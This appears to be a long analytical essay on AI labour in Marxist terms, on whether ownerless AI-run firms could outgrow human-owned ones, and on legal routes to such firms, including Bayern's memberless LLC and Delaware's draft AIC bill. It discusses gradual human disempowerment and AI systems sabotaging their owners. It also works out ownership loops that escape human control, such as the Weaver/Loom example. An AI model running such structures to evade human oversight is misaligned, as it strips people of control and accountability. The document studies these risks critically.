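Kjøsen answers the value objection by arguing that AI systems could be the missing workers. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* summarises an earlier paper of his as arguing that even sophisticated robots are what Marx called dead labour, the product of past work, and that only exploited living labour yields surplus value. But if AI systems had a general capacity to work and had to sell it to survive, they would have the same relation to an employer as the spinners do. Non.copyriot's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of *Inhuman Power*, takes the book to say that machines with human powers of perception and thought would change from fixed to variable capital and produce surplus value by themselves.

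Imagine an AI system does the spinners' work and uses £20 of electricity and computing a day. If the mill owner owns the system, the £20 is a running cost like coal. Constant capital is £100, there are no wages, and by Marx's accounting there is no surplus value. Now suppose nobody owns the system and it must hire itself out to pay for its own electricity. The mill owner pays it £20 a day. If its work adds £30 of value, the accounts are the same as they were with human spinners, and the mill owner gains £10.

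A Marxist who regards value as a social relation would expect surplus value to depend on who pays the electricity bill, though this may seem absurd when the spinning is identical in both cases. A loom, too, is capital in one setting and mere equipment in another. Wright rejects this defence as dogmatic because it repeats Marx's theory without showing why labour alone should be the source of profit. He thinks labour creates surplus value because people can work harder and find better ways of working. He calls machines that could do the same "hybrid capital", and thinks they would produce surplus value for as long as they kept up with human workers. He doesn't make this depend on whether the machine earns a wage.

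On Kjøsen's view, Marx's relation between capital and labour could in principle exist between an AI owner and AI workers, with no human being on either side. But a firm that can own an AI system outright has no obvious reason to set it free and pay it. An AI owner that could copy itself would have even less reason to hire. The wage relation would probably arise only if the law freed such systems or they could refuse to work. Wright thinks machines equal to us would very likely not take orders from us, and they might not take orders from an AI owner either.

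## Would firms without human owners outgrow the others?

Someone could choose to make an AI system an owner, or competition might bring this about without anyone choosing it. Human owners take money out of their firms to live on, and Marx's mill owner was torn between accumulating his profit and enjoying it. A firm with no human being at the end of its chain of ownership could put its whole profit into new machines. On this argument, it would grow faster than its rivals and might eventually squeeze them out.

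### Pueyo's equation

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo worked out a detailed version. He imagines superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, arriving in an economy where governments leave nearly every decision to markets. He also assumes that engineers can make AI systems pursue the goals they are given, so his scenario does not depend on a malfunction.

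Pueyo follows economists who hold that firms tend to maximise their growth, and that growth depends heavily on retained earnings, the part of its earnings that a firm keeps. For all the firms in an economy together, he writes:

RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

- RE is the firms' retained earnings for the year.
- F is what they produce from natural resources (R), labour (L) and capital (K). Here capital means equipment, including intelligent machines, and not Marx's relation between owners and workers. The small E stands for the environment, which also affects production.
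- w·L is the wage bill.
- i·K is what firms pay to households in dividends and interest.
- δ·K is wear on the equipment.
- g is net taxes.

Suppose firms have £2,000 of equipment and produce £1,000 of goods in a year. They pay £600 in wages, £100 to households in dividends and interest (i is 5 per cent) and £150 in taxes, and they lose £100 to wear (δ is also 5 per cent). They keep 1,000 − 600 − 100 − 150 − 100 = £50, enough to expand their equipment by 2.5 per cent. If they paid households no dividends or interest, they would keep £150 and could expand by 7.5 per cent.

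Pueyo thinks competition would push i towards zero, because firms that paid profits to households would probably lose out to firms with no effective owner or firms owned by other firms. Dividends between firms don't appear in the equation because one firm's payment is another's income. The same pressure would hold wages down to what workers need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines did everything better. Demand would then come almost entirely from firms' investment. Pueyo says this would serve no purpose, but that selection would produce it whatever goals the programmers had chosen.

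Pueyo notes that automated systems were already doing between half and two-thirds of American share trading, in reply to the possible defence that owners earn their income by deciding where capital should go. He calls the role of people who went on drawing profits "parasitic". Natural parasites live off organisms that surpass them in information and control, and survive by breeding fast enough to make up for heavy losses. Shareholders have no such strategy, so he expects payments to them to be unstable.

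The comparison between shareholders and tapeworms is weaker than it looks. Shareholders who did nothing for their company were already common in Marx's day, and such shareholders have collected dividends ever since. Unlike a tapeworm, they have a claim that courts enforce, and they or earlier investors put up money the company needed. Pueyo's equation also has no separate term for rent. An ownerless firm that paid no dividends might still have to pay human landowners, and it can't manufacture land.

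### What an owner's spending costs

If two firms start with equal capital and both earn 10 per cent a year on it, one that pays out 40 per cent of its profit grows by 6 per cent a year, while one that keeps everything grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, the first is about 5.7 times its original size (1.06³⁰) and the second about 17.4 times (1.10³⁰), so the second has three-quarters of their combined capital. After a century, it has almost 98 per cent.

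However, an owner who receives a dividend need not spend it. If he buys shares in another firm, his money keeps accumulating there. His fortune grows more slowly because of the part of the profit he consumes, and for a rich owner this part can be tiny. Someone with £1 billion who earns 10 per cent and spends £1 million a year consumes 1 per cent of his profit.

| Share of profit the owner spends | Yearly growth of his fortune | Size after 30 years | Years until an ownerless firm is twice as large |
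|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 5.7 times | 19 |
| 10% | 9% | 13.3 times | 76 |
| 1% | 9.9% | 17.0 times | 762 |
| 0% | 10% | 17.4 times | Never |

The billionaire falls behind so slowly that one bad investment would set him back more than centuries of paying for dinners. His firm also doesn't have to pay him anything. Under Warren Buffett, who took control in 1965, the American company Berkshire Hathaway paid one dividend, in 1967. Shareholders who wanted cash could sell their shares to other investors, which cost the company nothing.

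Humanity as a whole can't be as frugal as one billionaire. If wages disappeared, everyone's food would have to come out of firms' output, through dividends, rent or taxes. But how much this slows growth depends on how much people consume compared with the capital they own. If their capital grew a hundredfold and their consumption tenfold, they would consume a tenth as large a share of their capital as before.

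### What could slow an ownerless firm

The 10 per cent return might not last. A firm usually takes its best opportunities first, and a mill that keeps adding looms eventually runs short of customers. Suppose the ownerless firm earns 10 per cent for ten years, 7 per cent for the next ten and 4 per cent for the ten after that. It grows to about 7.6 times its original size. That is only a third larger than the firm that pays out 40 per cent, if that firm stays small enough to keep earning 10 per cent. An ownerless firm could avoid falling returns by moving into other trades, but if every firm were ownerless, there would be fewer profitable trades to move into.

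A new firm has no profits to retain, so it has to raise its first money from others, who will usually want a return. Even an established ownerless firm may grow faster if it pays people for the use of their money. If it earns 10 per cent on its capital and has £100 of its own, it grows by 10 per cent. If it also borrows £100 from savers at 5 per cent, it earns £20, pays £5 in interest and grows by 15 per cent. Dividends can have the same effect. If they attract investors who buy new shares worth 5 per cent of the first firm's capital each year, that firm grows by 11 per cent and overtakes its ownerless rival. Pueyo's equation includes the money firms pay to households but leaves out the money households put into firms.

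Governments can also tax the profits that an ownerless firm doesn't pay out to owners. A tax of 40 per cent on the firm's profits, with no equivalent tax on its rival, would cut its growth to 6 per cent. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes a harsher measure. In 1969 the United States Congress limited a charitable foundation and its associates to 20 per cent of a company's voting shares. A foundation that held more paid a tax of 10 per cent of the excess, and then 200 per cent if it still hadn't sold. Supporters of the law argued that foundations would accept lower returns than investors and so give their companies an unfair advantage. They pointed to one foundation with controlling interests in 26 corporations, including a newspaper, a radio station, several banks and three large hotels. The law virtually eliminated foundation-owned companies in the United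 States.

Pueyo doubts that governments could control superintelligent firms so easily. Governments already compete with one another in a global market, and he expects them to depend more and more on the automated systems they would have to regulate. He may be right about a late stage of his scenario, but an ownerless firm first has to get through the early stages, when it is small and may face legal barriers to existing.

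In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers tend to spend "free cash flow" on projects that aren't worth their cost. Free cash flow is the cash a firm has left after funding every project that earns more than the cost of its capital. Managers prefer to keep this money because a larger firm gives them more power and often more pay. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, American oil companies kept drilling when buying reserves was cheaper, and they bought businesses they knew little about, including the retailer Montgomery Ward. Jensen concluded that dividends, and especially debts the firm is bound to repay, protect investors by leaving managers less cash to spend.

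In the two-firm example, the ownerless firm stays ahead only while it earns more than 6 per cent. If bad projects reduce its return to 5 per cent, it grows by 5 per cent and falls behind, even though it pays nothing to owners. An AI manager may not spend the firm's money on a bigger salary or a grander office for itself, but it could still invest badly, and the firm would have no shareholders to ask for the money back.

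### Firms that belong to foundations

The nearest thing to a test comes from Denmark, where industrial foundations own many of the largest companies, including Novo Nordisk, Maersk and Carlsberg. Typically, an entrepreneur gives his shares to a foundation and can never take them back. Under the foundation's charter, its board must look after the company and, in most cases, use the dividends for a charitable purpose. Like Rockefeller's General Education Board, the foundation itself has no owner. Thomsen estimates that such companies account for 5 per cent of Danish employment and 70 per cent of the value of the country's stock market.

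Thomsen finds that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as others, although, as he points out, economic theory gives several reasons why they should fail. Nobody has a personal claim to the profits, no outsider can take the company over and dismiss its managers, and most foundation boards choose their own successors. But foundation-owned companies don't grow faster than others. From 2000 to 2012, those in Denmark grew by 4.8 per cent a year on average, while other companies grew by 6.7 per cent. At those rates, a foundation-owned company would grow to 1.76 times its original size over twelve years, and another company to 2.18 times.

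This is the opposite of what the selection argument predicts, and the reasons are financial. Foundations want to keep control, so they avoid issuing new shares that would dilute it, and they dislike borrowing to buy other firms. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) warns that foundation-owned firms may grow more slowly if they can't raise money by selling shares to the public.

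The comparison isn't a clean test of Pueyo's argument. A foundation that supports hospitals or research takes dividends out of its company, just as a human owner does, and its charter may put the company's survival ahead of growth. Foundations also don't receive companies at random. Cautious founders may have built slow-growing companies before any foundation owned them. When researchers compared firms that changed to foundation ownership with similar firms that didn't, they found no significant effect on performance.

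Selection also depends on survival, because a firm that fails loses what it gained by growing. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 Danish foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with the roughly 50,000 other Danish firms above the same minimum size. They estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for other firms. The foundation-owned firms also relied less on debt. On average, equity financed 52 per cent of their assets, compared with 42 per cent at other firms.

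A rough calculation shows that slower-growing firms could come to dominate by outlasting the rest. If 100 firms of each kind started at the same size and the growth rates of 2000 to 2012 held for 40 years, the 30 surviving foundation-owned firms would each be about 6.5 times their original size, and the 10 surviving firms of the other kind about 13.4 times. The foundation-owned group would have roughly doubled in total size, while the other group would have grown by only about a third.

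But the 40-year figures exaggerate the advantage. A founder usually gives a foundation a company that already exists, so firms that failed young could never become foundation-owned. The researchers also counted many mergers as failures to survive, although a merged firm's factories may keep running under another name. Foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or merge in any given year. A family that intends to keep its business may be nearly as durable an owner as a foundation.

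The same study gives some reason to doubt that managers without human owners do as they please. Adjusting for the number of managers in each firm, managers generally left foundation-owned firms less often than other firms. After a loss-making year, however, departures rose more sharply at foundation-owned firms than at others, especially family firms. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that families find it hard to dismiss their own members. A foundation's board can evidently do some of the monitoring that Jensen expected from shareholders, though its members are people with reputations to protect.

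Boards don't always do this well. In Italy, foundations became major owners of banks after a 1990 reform. Local politicians dominated many of the boards, and the foundation-owned banks had more bad loans than others. When the Dutch retailer Ahold had an accounting scandal, a foundation influenced by the company's managers controlled 63 per cent of the votes.

Norway had savings banks with no shareholders. Depositors and other groups elected representatives, who chose the directors. From 1985 to 2002 these banks earned 0.88 per cent a year on their assets, while commercial banks with shareholders earned 0.32 per cent. The savings banks did especially well during the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992 because they had taken fewer risks. The savings banks did not drive the commercial banks out of business, and many savings banks later reorganised under foundations.

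IE University's more recent *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, which covers 28 countries, likewise finds that foundation-owned firms remain financially competitive with family-owned and investor-owned ones. Firms can evidently survive for a long time without human owners, but none of this evidence suggests that such firms outgrow the others.

### Capital that outlives its owners' power

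Pueyo expects human owners to lose out as AI improves. The blogger L Rudolf L instead expects the people who own capital when AI replaces human labour to become more powerful than the rich are now. Talent is hard to buy now because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. L Rudolf L's example is the rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. An AI system as good as the best engineer would be easier to hire, since anyone who could pay for the computing could run a copy. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people without money would lose the chance to rise by working.

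In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to L Rudolf L, Scott Alexander summarises why the distribution of wealth might then stop changing. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return. Someone with £900 and someone with £100 would always have 90 and 10 per cent of their combined wealth, however fast the economy grew.

This follows only if they also spend the same share of their returns. An ownerless firm that spent nothing on consumption would gain on both of them, but only slowly if they were rich and lived modestly. L Rudolf L's argument is about people with capital gaining on people without it, and he also worries that states and companies would have less reason to care about people in general.

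Before L Rudolf L's essay started a debate, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that capital wouldn't protect human owners. His main evidence is the decline of the landed aristocracy. When industrialisation began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. The new factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats should have been able to buy the industrial economy as it grew, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best.

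Millidge thinks several things went wrong for landowners that could also go wrong for people who own capital today. The most profitable capital took new forms, so owning land was no longer enough. Much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in, because a founder could start with one factory and pay for the next out of its profits. Investors also knew less about a business than the people running it. A landlord knew what a field would yield but not what a cotton mill on the same site would earn, so he couldn't charge the mill owner the full amount the site was worth to the mill. Millidge calls this "value leakage". AI systems that could keep some of the value that owners failed to capture would have capital of their own to invest.

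Millidge argues that even if only 1 per cent of the gain on the original owners' capital leaked to newcomers, the owners would eventually be left with a negligible share. This is right in principle, but it would take an extremely long time. Their share would fall by half a per cent each time the economy doubled, so it would take about 138 doublings to fall to half. The economy would then have to be more than 10⁴¹ times its original size, and it would surely run out of energy and materials long before that. If newcomers took half of the gain, which Millidge thinks is more realistic, the original owners' share would fall to 42 per cent after three doublings. They would still be more than three times as rich, which is why he expects people to lose power even while their living standards rise.

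The mill owners who overtook the aristocrats also differ from AI systems in that nobody else had a legal claim to what they made. If an AI system belongs to a person or company, so does whatever it gains. The aristocracy's decline is good evidence that one group of owners can replace another despite starting with far less capital. To apply this evidence to AI owners, Millidge has to assume that AI systems will be able to keep property.

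Readers of the reposted essay disagreed about how the aristocrats fared. One objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another that only a tiny fraction of the old landowning class still lives on rents. Some nobles became industrialists and did well. A different objection is that the aristocrats couldn't rely on the people who ran the new factories. Landlords who started with a tenth of the capital might have kept their share if a tenth of all industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to enriching them. Reliable AI systems could give human owners that kind of help. Whether they do depends on how well engineers can make them serve their owners. Pueyo took for granted that engineers can do this, but Millidge does not.

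### Keeping the shares and losing control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of the economy even if nobody took their property. They observe that today's economy serves people mainly because it depends on their work and spending. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, so firms have to please people to make money. If AI systems replace workers, most people lose their wages and, as a result, their influence over what firms produce.

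Competition would also put pressure on the people who make decisions. A company that requires a person to check every investment will be slower than one that leaves investment to AI systems. Its managers would be in much the same position as the second mill owner, and Kulveit and colleagues think companies that drop these checks would eventually displace those that keep them. Shareholders might still have the legal right to intervene, but would understand too little of the business to use it. Kulveit and colleagues also mention in passing that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

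They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich through dividends or government payments, but their share of the economy shrinks. In the absolute case, they struggle to get what they need. AI firms might outbid them for land and energy, making food expensive while entertainment became almost free. Pueyo makes the same point in disputing the idea that a tiny share of a gigantic economy would be plenty for everyone. If a household's income doubles while the price of food rises fivefold, it can buy less than half as much food as before.

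Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of this unconvincing. He argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and superhuman AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would come from capital and go to human owners. He makes an exception for AI systems that sabotage their owners' interests.

Davidson is more convincing on this point. Competition can force an owner to hand decisions to an AI system without forcing him to hand over the profit, and index-fund investors already receive dividends from companies they know nothing about. But as he acknowledges, only a small fraction of people own much capital, so his reply is more reassuring for owners than for humanity as a whole. Owners would also depend more on their property than they do now. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living,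 but one bad law or successful fraud could ruin someone who lives entirely on dividends.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption matters because compounding takes time. The ownerless firm in the first example takes 19 years to become twice as large as a rival that pays out 40 per cent, and a war, a financial collapse or a political revolt during those years could stop the investment its growth depends on.

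O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, take up Pueyo's warning and propose turning the leading AI laboratories into not-for-profit organisations. Pueyo's most dangerous firms are technically non-profits too, because they pay no shareholders and use everything they earn to grow, and nobody could tell them to stop. But O'Neill and colleagues also want collective ownership and a purpose other than growth, which would let people decide what happens to the money a firm keeps.

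## What the law requires of an owner

An ownerless firm can outgrow its rivals only if it keeps what it earns, and it can keep money, machines and land only if other people treat them as its own. In chapter 2 of *Capital*, Marx similarly says that people who exchange goods must recognise one another as private owners. An AI system might run a mill well, but if nobody recognised it as the owner of the yarn, anyone could take the yarn.

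### The owner as a legal person

In *The General Theory of Law and Marxism* (1924), the Soviet legal theorist Evgeny Pashukanis built a theory of law on that chapter. Lawyers call anyone who can hold rights and owe duties a legal subject, or legal person. Pashukanis asked why modern law treats all legal subjects as formally equal, when medieval law gave nobles, guild members and serfs different rights. He traced the change to the market. When a spinner sells a day's work to a mill owner, each must own what he offers and be free to refuse, and neither man's birth matters to the sale. Pashukanis concluded that the legal subject is this owner of commodities, described in general terms.

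Pashukanis observed that the law had separated having rights from exercising them. The legal subject had become something like a mathematical point where rights are gathered, and a representative could act for it, as a guardian does for a child who inherits a business. A company fits this description even better, since it can never sign anything itself. So ownership may not be restricted to human beings, although Marx's description of commodity owners as having wills seems to imply that it is.

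Under Roman law, a slave could run a shop with a fund, the *peculium*, that his master set aside for him. The slave did the bargaining, but in law he was a thing, and whatever he gained belonged to his master. If the shop failed, the master was generally liable for no more than the fund. So whoever does the bargaining need not be an owner, provided that a recognised owner takes the gains and bears some liability for the debts.

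Critics such as the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen complained that Pashukanis reduced law to private dealings. The complaint matters here because a legislature can create or abolish a kind of legal person even when commerce doesn't seem to require it. Whether a company can own a mill with no human behind it therefore depends a good deal on the wording of statutes.

### A company with no members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of firm whose owners, called members, are normally not liable for its debts. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that existing law already allowed an LLC to operate with software in charge and no members at all. His route has three steps:

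1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, which commits the company to do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The person withdraws, and the company has no members.

If this works, the LLC is still a legal person that can own a mill and hire spinners, and nobody has the right to overrule the software. The software owns nothing and acts for the company as a guardian acts for a child.

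*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains why other types of firm are less suitable. A Delaware corporation must have a board of directors, and every director must be a natural person (a human being). The model statute for corporations lets shareholders do without a board if they all agree, but control then passes to them. Two people could form a partnership, bind it to follow the software, and then leave. However, the law defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, so the partnership would probably not survive their departure.

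Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days with no members. But Fagan points out that this rule isn't on the act's list of grounds for dissolution that an operating agreement cannot change. Read literally, the act lets Bayern's founder use the operating agreement to override the rule before withdrawing.

Under the uniform act, a founder who withdraws from the LLC loses the right to take part in running it but keeps the right to any distributions. If the LLC pays out $100,000 a year, the founder still receives it, like a shareholder who never attends a meeting. A human is then still the residual claimant, although software makes all the decisions. The company becomes ownerless only if the founder also gives up the right to distributions.

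The lawyer Matthew Scherer and other critics doubt that courts would accept Bayern's reading. A judge could reasonably hold that legislators let people adjust the 90-day rule to give heirs time to settle an estate, not to let a company operate permanently without members. It is less clear who would bring the case, since under the uniform act a company's members are the ones who can ask a court to dissolve it, and this company has none. A state can dissolve an LLC that fails to file its reports or pay its fees, but software can easily do both on time.

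Fagan thinks the law probably prohibits firms with no human managers or owners, and he says elsewhere that natural persons must sit at the top of any chain of ownership. The second claim is too strong, because nobody owns an American non-profit corporation or a Danish foundation, and both are legal. Both do have people on their boards, so the law has been stricter about who governs a firm than about who owns it.

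In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki treated Bayern's argument as a warning. He defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity that no human controls. LoPucki argued that software could lawfully control most types of entity in most countries, and that a government would struggle to enforce a ban. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration to another state or country, and some states and countries compete for registration fees. He expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime and other antisocial business, where having no human controller to punish is a particular advantage.

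LoPucki's argument about registration is the more persuasive part of his case. A criminal enterprise still needs suppliers, customers and usually a bank, any of which may ask who they are dealing with. But a lawful firm could move to whichever state had the most welcoming rules, as companies already do. His definition also leaves room for human owners, since people may collect the profits of a company they do not control.

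### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Romanova wrote in 2025 that no country had legislation on how autonomous AI systems should take part in running companies. Delaware may soon have some. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The magazine *Government Technology* reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the rules.

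The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It would allow AICs only in a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can excuse firms from some regulations. An AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes decisions and acts on preset goals without routine human supervision.

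Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes a plan to give an AI agent its own legal entity, an AIC, which the agent runs but doesn't own. An AIC has exactly one member, which must be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The member puts in the opening capital as cash or assets easily turned into cash. The agent may decide to distribute profits, but only the member has a right to them and can receive them. The member can also change the agent's abilities and training, or dissolve the company at any time.

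The agent is easier to replace than the member. If an AIC loses its agent, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and no operating agreement can change this, so the draft closes the gap that Bayern found in the uniform act. A human member loses membership at death, and any member loses it on going bankrupt. Unlike heirs in the *Grundrisse*, a dead member's heirs would not simply take his place. They could expect whatever remained after the company's debts were paid, but not a running business, unless someone had arranged a transfer in time.

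The draft presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its training and intends the results a prudent person would have foreseen, so no one has to settle whether it has a mind. John Nay, founder of Norm Ai and a supporter of the bill, has defended this approach with the legal scholar Daniel Gervais. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they argue that a court can attribute intentions to an AI system without making it a legal person. Courts may therefore treat an agent as having a will in much the sense that Marx's explanation of the mill requires, which would help it to act for an owner without making it an owner.

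### Could a memberless LLC own an AIC?

Since an LLC can be the member of an AIC, someone might try to use one of Bayern's memberless LLCs, but the Delaware General Assembly's draft makes this difficult. Only a Delaware LLC qualifies, which excludes LLCs formed under other states' versions of the uniform act. Delaware's own LLC statute dissolves a company with no members unless a new one joins within 90 days or another period that the operating agreement sets. A dissolved entity can no longer be the member of an AIC, and an AIC without a member also dissolves, so both companies would have to start winding up.

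A founder could write an LLC operating agreement that allows 500 years for finding a new member. Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, would have little reason to accept that the period was really meant for that purpose.

A loop is more promising. Iwai's companies escaped outside control by owning one another. The draft prevents two AICs from doing this because one AIC may not be the member of another, but it doesn't forbid an AIC to own an ordinary LLC. Suppose a founder owns Weaver LLC, which is the member of Loom AIC, and then gives Weaver LLC to Loom AIC. Each company is now the other's member, and no human owns either. The draft's transfer rules would not stop the founder, because they cover ownership of the AIC but not of its member.

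| Proposed member of an AIC | Does the draft's wording allow it? | Who is behind the member? |
|---|---|---|
| A human being | Yes, but only an entity can apply to the sandbox | That person |
| A Delaware LLC with a human owner | Yes | Its owner |
| A Delaware LLC with no members | Not for long, because it dissolves | Nobody |
| An LLC from another state | No | Anyone or nobody |
| Another AIC | No | That AIC's member |
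| A Delaware LLC that the AIC itself owns | Not expressly forbidden | Nobody |
| A Delaware non-profit corporation | Apparently yes | A board, but no owner |

Officials could still break the loop. They must approve every application, and they can shut down an AIC that they think is acting against public policy. The member's representative must be a living human, though this could be a lawyer with no stake in the company. The member must also add capital if the AIC runs short. If Loom lost $200,000, Weaver would have to make up the shortfall, but Weaver's only money would be what Loom had already paid it. A creditor or the state's Attorney General could then ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve Loom.

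The non-profit corporation is a much less artificial route. It would make the AIC an ownerless firm without any loop. The closest comparison would be a Danish foundation whose company had software as its chief executive. People on the non-profit's board could still replace the agent or close the company. The draft therefore doesn't require a human owner, but in practice it comes close to requiring people who can intervene.

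### Who pays when the agent does harm

The sponsors' main argument is that requiring an AI agent to work through a registered company gives an injured customer someone to sue and some money to claim. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that AI agents can already do business on their own, and that a ban would drive them offshore or onto anonymous networks. The AIC must tell the businesses it deals with who its member is, when the trial ends and how to complain. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, similarly argues that the law can't work on AI agents without ways to identify who is responsible and ensure that funds are available.

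The sponsors have their own interests. Patibanda-Sanchez would administer the sandbox, and Nay's company leads the partnership that is developing it. The news site Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez named fees from AICs as a benefit. In an announcement on Delaware News, the state's official news service, she had told "global AI leaders" that Delaware was where they would want to be. These interests don't refute the argument about responsibility, but they fit LoPucki's prediction that places that earn money from registering companies would welcome algorithmic ones.

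In return for joining the trial, owners would get limited liability, which John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, compares with the protection that any LLC gives. An owner generally doesn't have to pay for harm the AIC does if the company was "adequately capitalized" at the time. This means that its assets exceeded its debts by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and that it held at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The protection doesn't cover an owner who uses the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or who lets it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose.

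Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has assets of $500,000 and debts of $350,000. Its net assets are $150,000, so it passes the test with $50,000 to spare. Its agent then makes a mistake that costs a customer $2 million. Creditors now have claims of $2.35 million on assets of $500,000, so if they share equally, the customer gets about $426,000. The member loses the $150,000 its company was worth but keeps the profits it took out in earlier years.

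Another clause may defeat the shield. The member must keep adding capital so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. After the accident, the AIC would need more than $2.45 million in assets to meet that standard. Read literally, the clause requires the member to contribute more than $1.95 million, which is the sort of loss the shield is meant to prevent. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

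Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would protect its owners as intended. The clause on adding capital somewhat supports her doubt. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI system in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also thinks the shield looks too generous and that its sponsors haven't justified it well. These criticisms are compatible, since the present wording guarantees neither protection for owners nor payment for customers.

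James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he asked for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do about AI. Comer fears that owners would use AICs to escape liability for reckless acts by their AI agents. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Ars Technica report, adds that he suspects some backers of wanting rules that would keep out competitors.

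Much of Comer's objection applies to limited liability in general, which has always let owners keep past profits without covering later losses. But an AIC raises a further problem, because its liability shield depends mainly on how much money is in the company and hardly at all on how carefully anyone watches the agent. An owner who has put in enough capital does little to strengthen the shield by checking the agent's work, though he may still want to protect his investment. Both Comer and the sponsors assume that a human being, or a company with human owners, will collect the profits.

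On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. A state representative has said that the legislature won't consider it before 2027. To pass, the bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. Quinn also notes that many of the records that companies give regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Journalists might therefore find it hard to learn who is behind a particular AIC.

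### Laws against AI persons

Other states have moved to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids any governmental body from recognising AI systems, plants, bodies of water or the weather as persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as directors, officers or managers of a company.

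A ban on AI personhood would not necessarily stop Bayern's founder, because in his scheme the LLC is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. Delaware's draft similarly counts an AI agent as a "person" only in its role as manager. The Ohio bill is better suited to stopping him because it also covers that role. But American courts generally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it is registered, so Ohio could keep AI managers out of Ohio companies but would have more trouble with a Delaware company that opened a mill in Ohio.

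By contrast, Milei's bill in Argentina would make human shareholders optional. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* notes that Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already recognise organisations that run on software, but their laws still assume that a human is involved somewhere. Under a law like Milei's, a founder wouldn't need to look for loopholes to form a company without human shareholders.

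### AI systems nobody can trace

All these laws concern firms that register. Fagan considers AI systems that do business without anyone knowing who owns them. He imagines software that gathers news stories from the internet, sends them to subscribers as a newsletter, collects payments and pays for its own computing. If every record of the owner disappeared, the newsletter would still go out.

It might even do better than before. Suppose two such newsletters each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital and reinvest it, but only the traceable one pays tax, at 25 per cent. The traceable one grows by 7.5 per cent a year and the other by 10 per cent, so after 30 years the untaxed one is about twice as large. Avoiding tax is a more realistic way for a firm to outgrow its rivals than avoiding a rich owner's personal spending. The tax saving also gives a human owner a reason to hide. The economist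 Tyler Cowen has warned that people might renounce ownership of an AI system and keep using its services tax-free.

Cowen thinks that when an AI system creates another without instructions, nobody owns the new one. Fagan disagrees if the new system can be traced to its origin. In his example, a company called Parent makes an AI system that becomes known as Orphan, Inc. Orphan searches patent databases, works out useful techniques and sells them as trade secrets. Fagan would give Orphan's earnings to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which new property goes to the owner of whatever it came from, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Companies would invest less in such systems if they lost what the systems produced.

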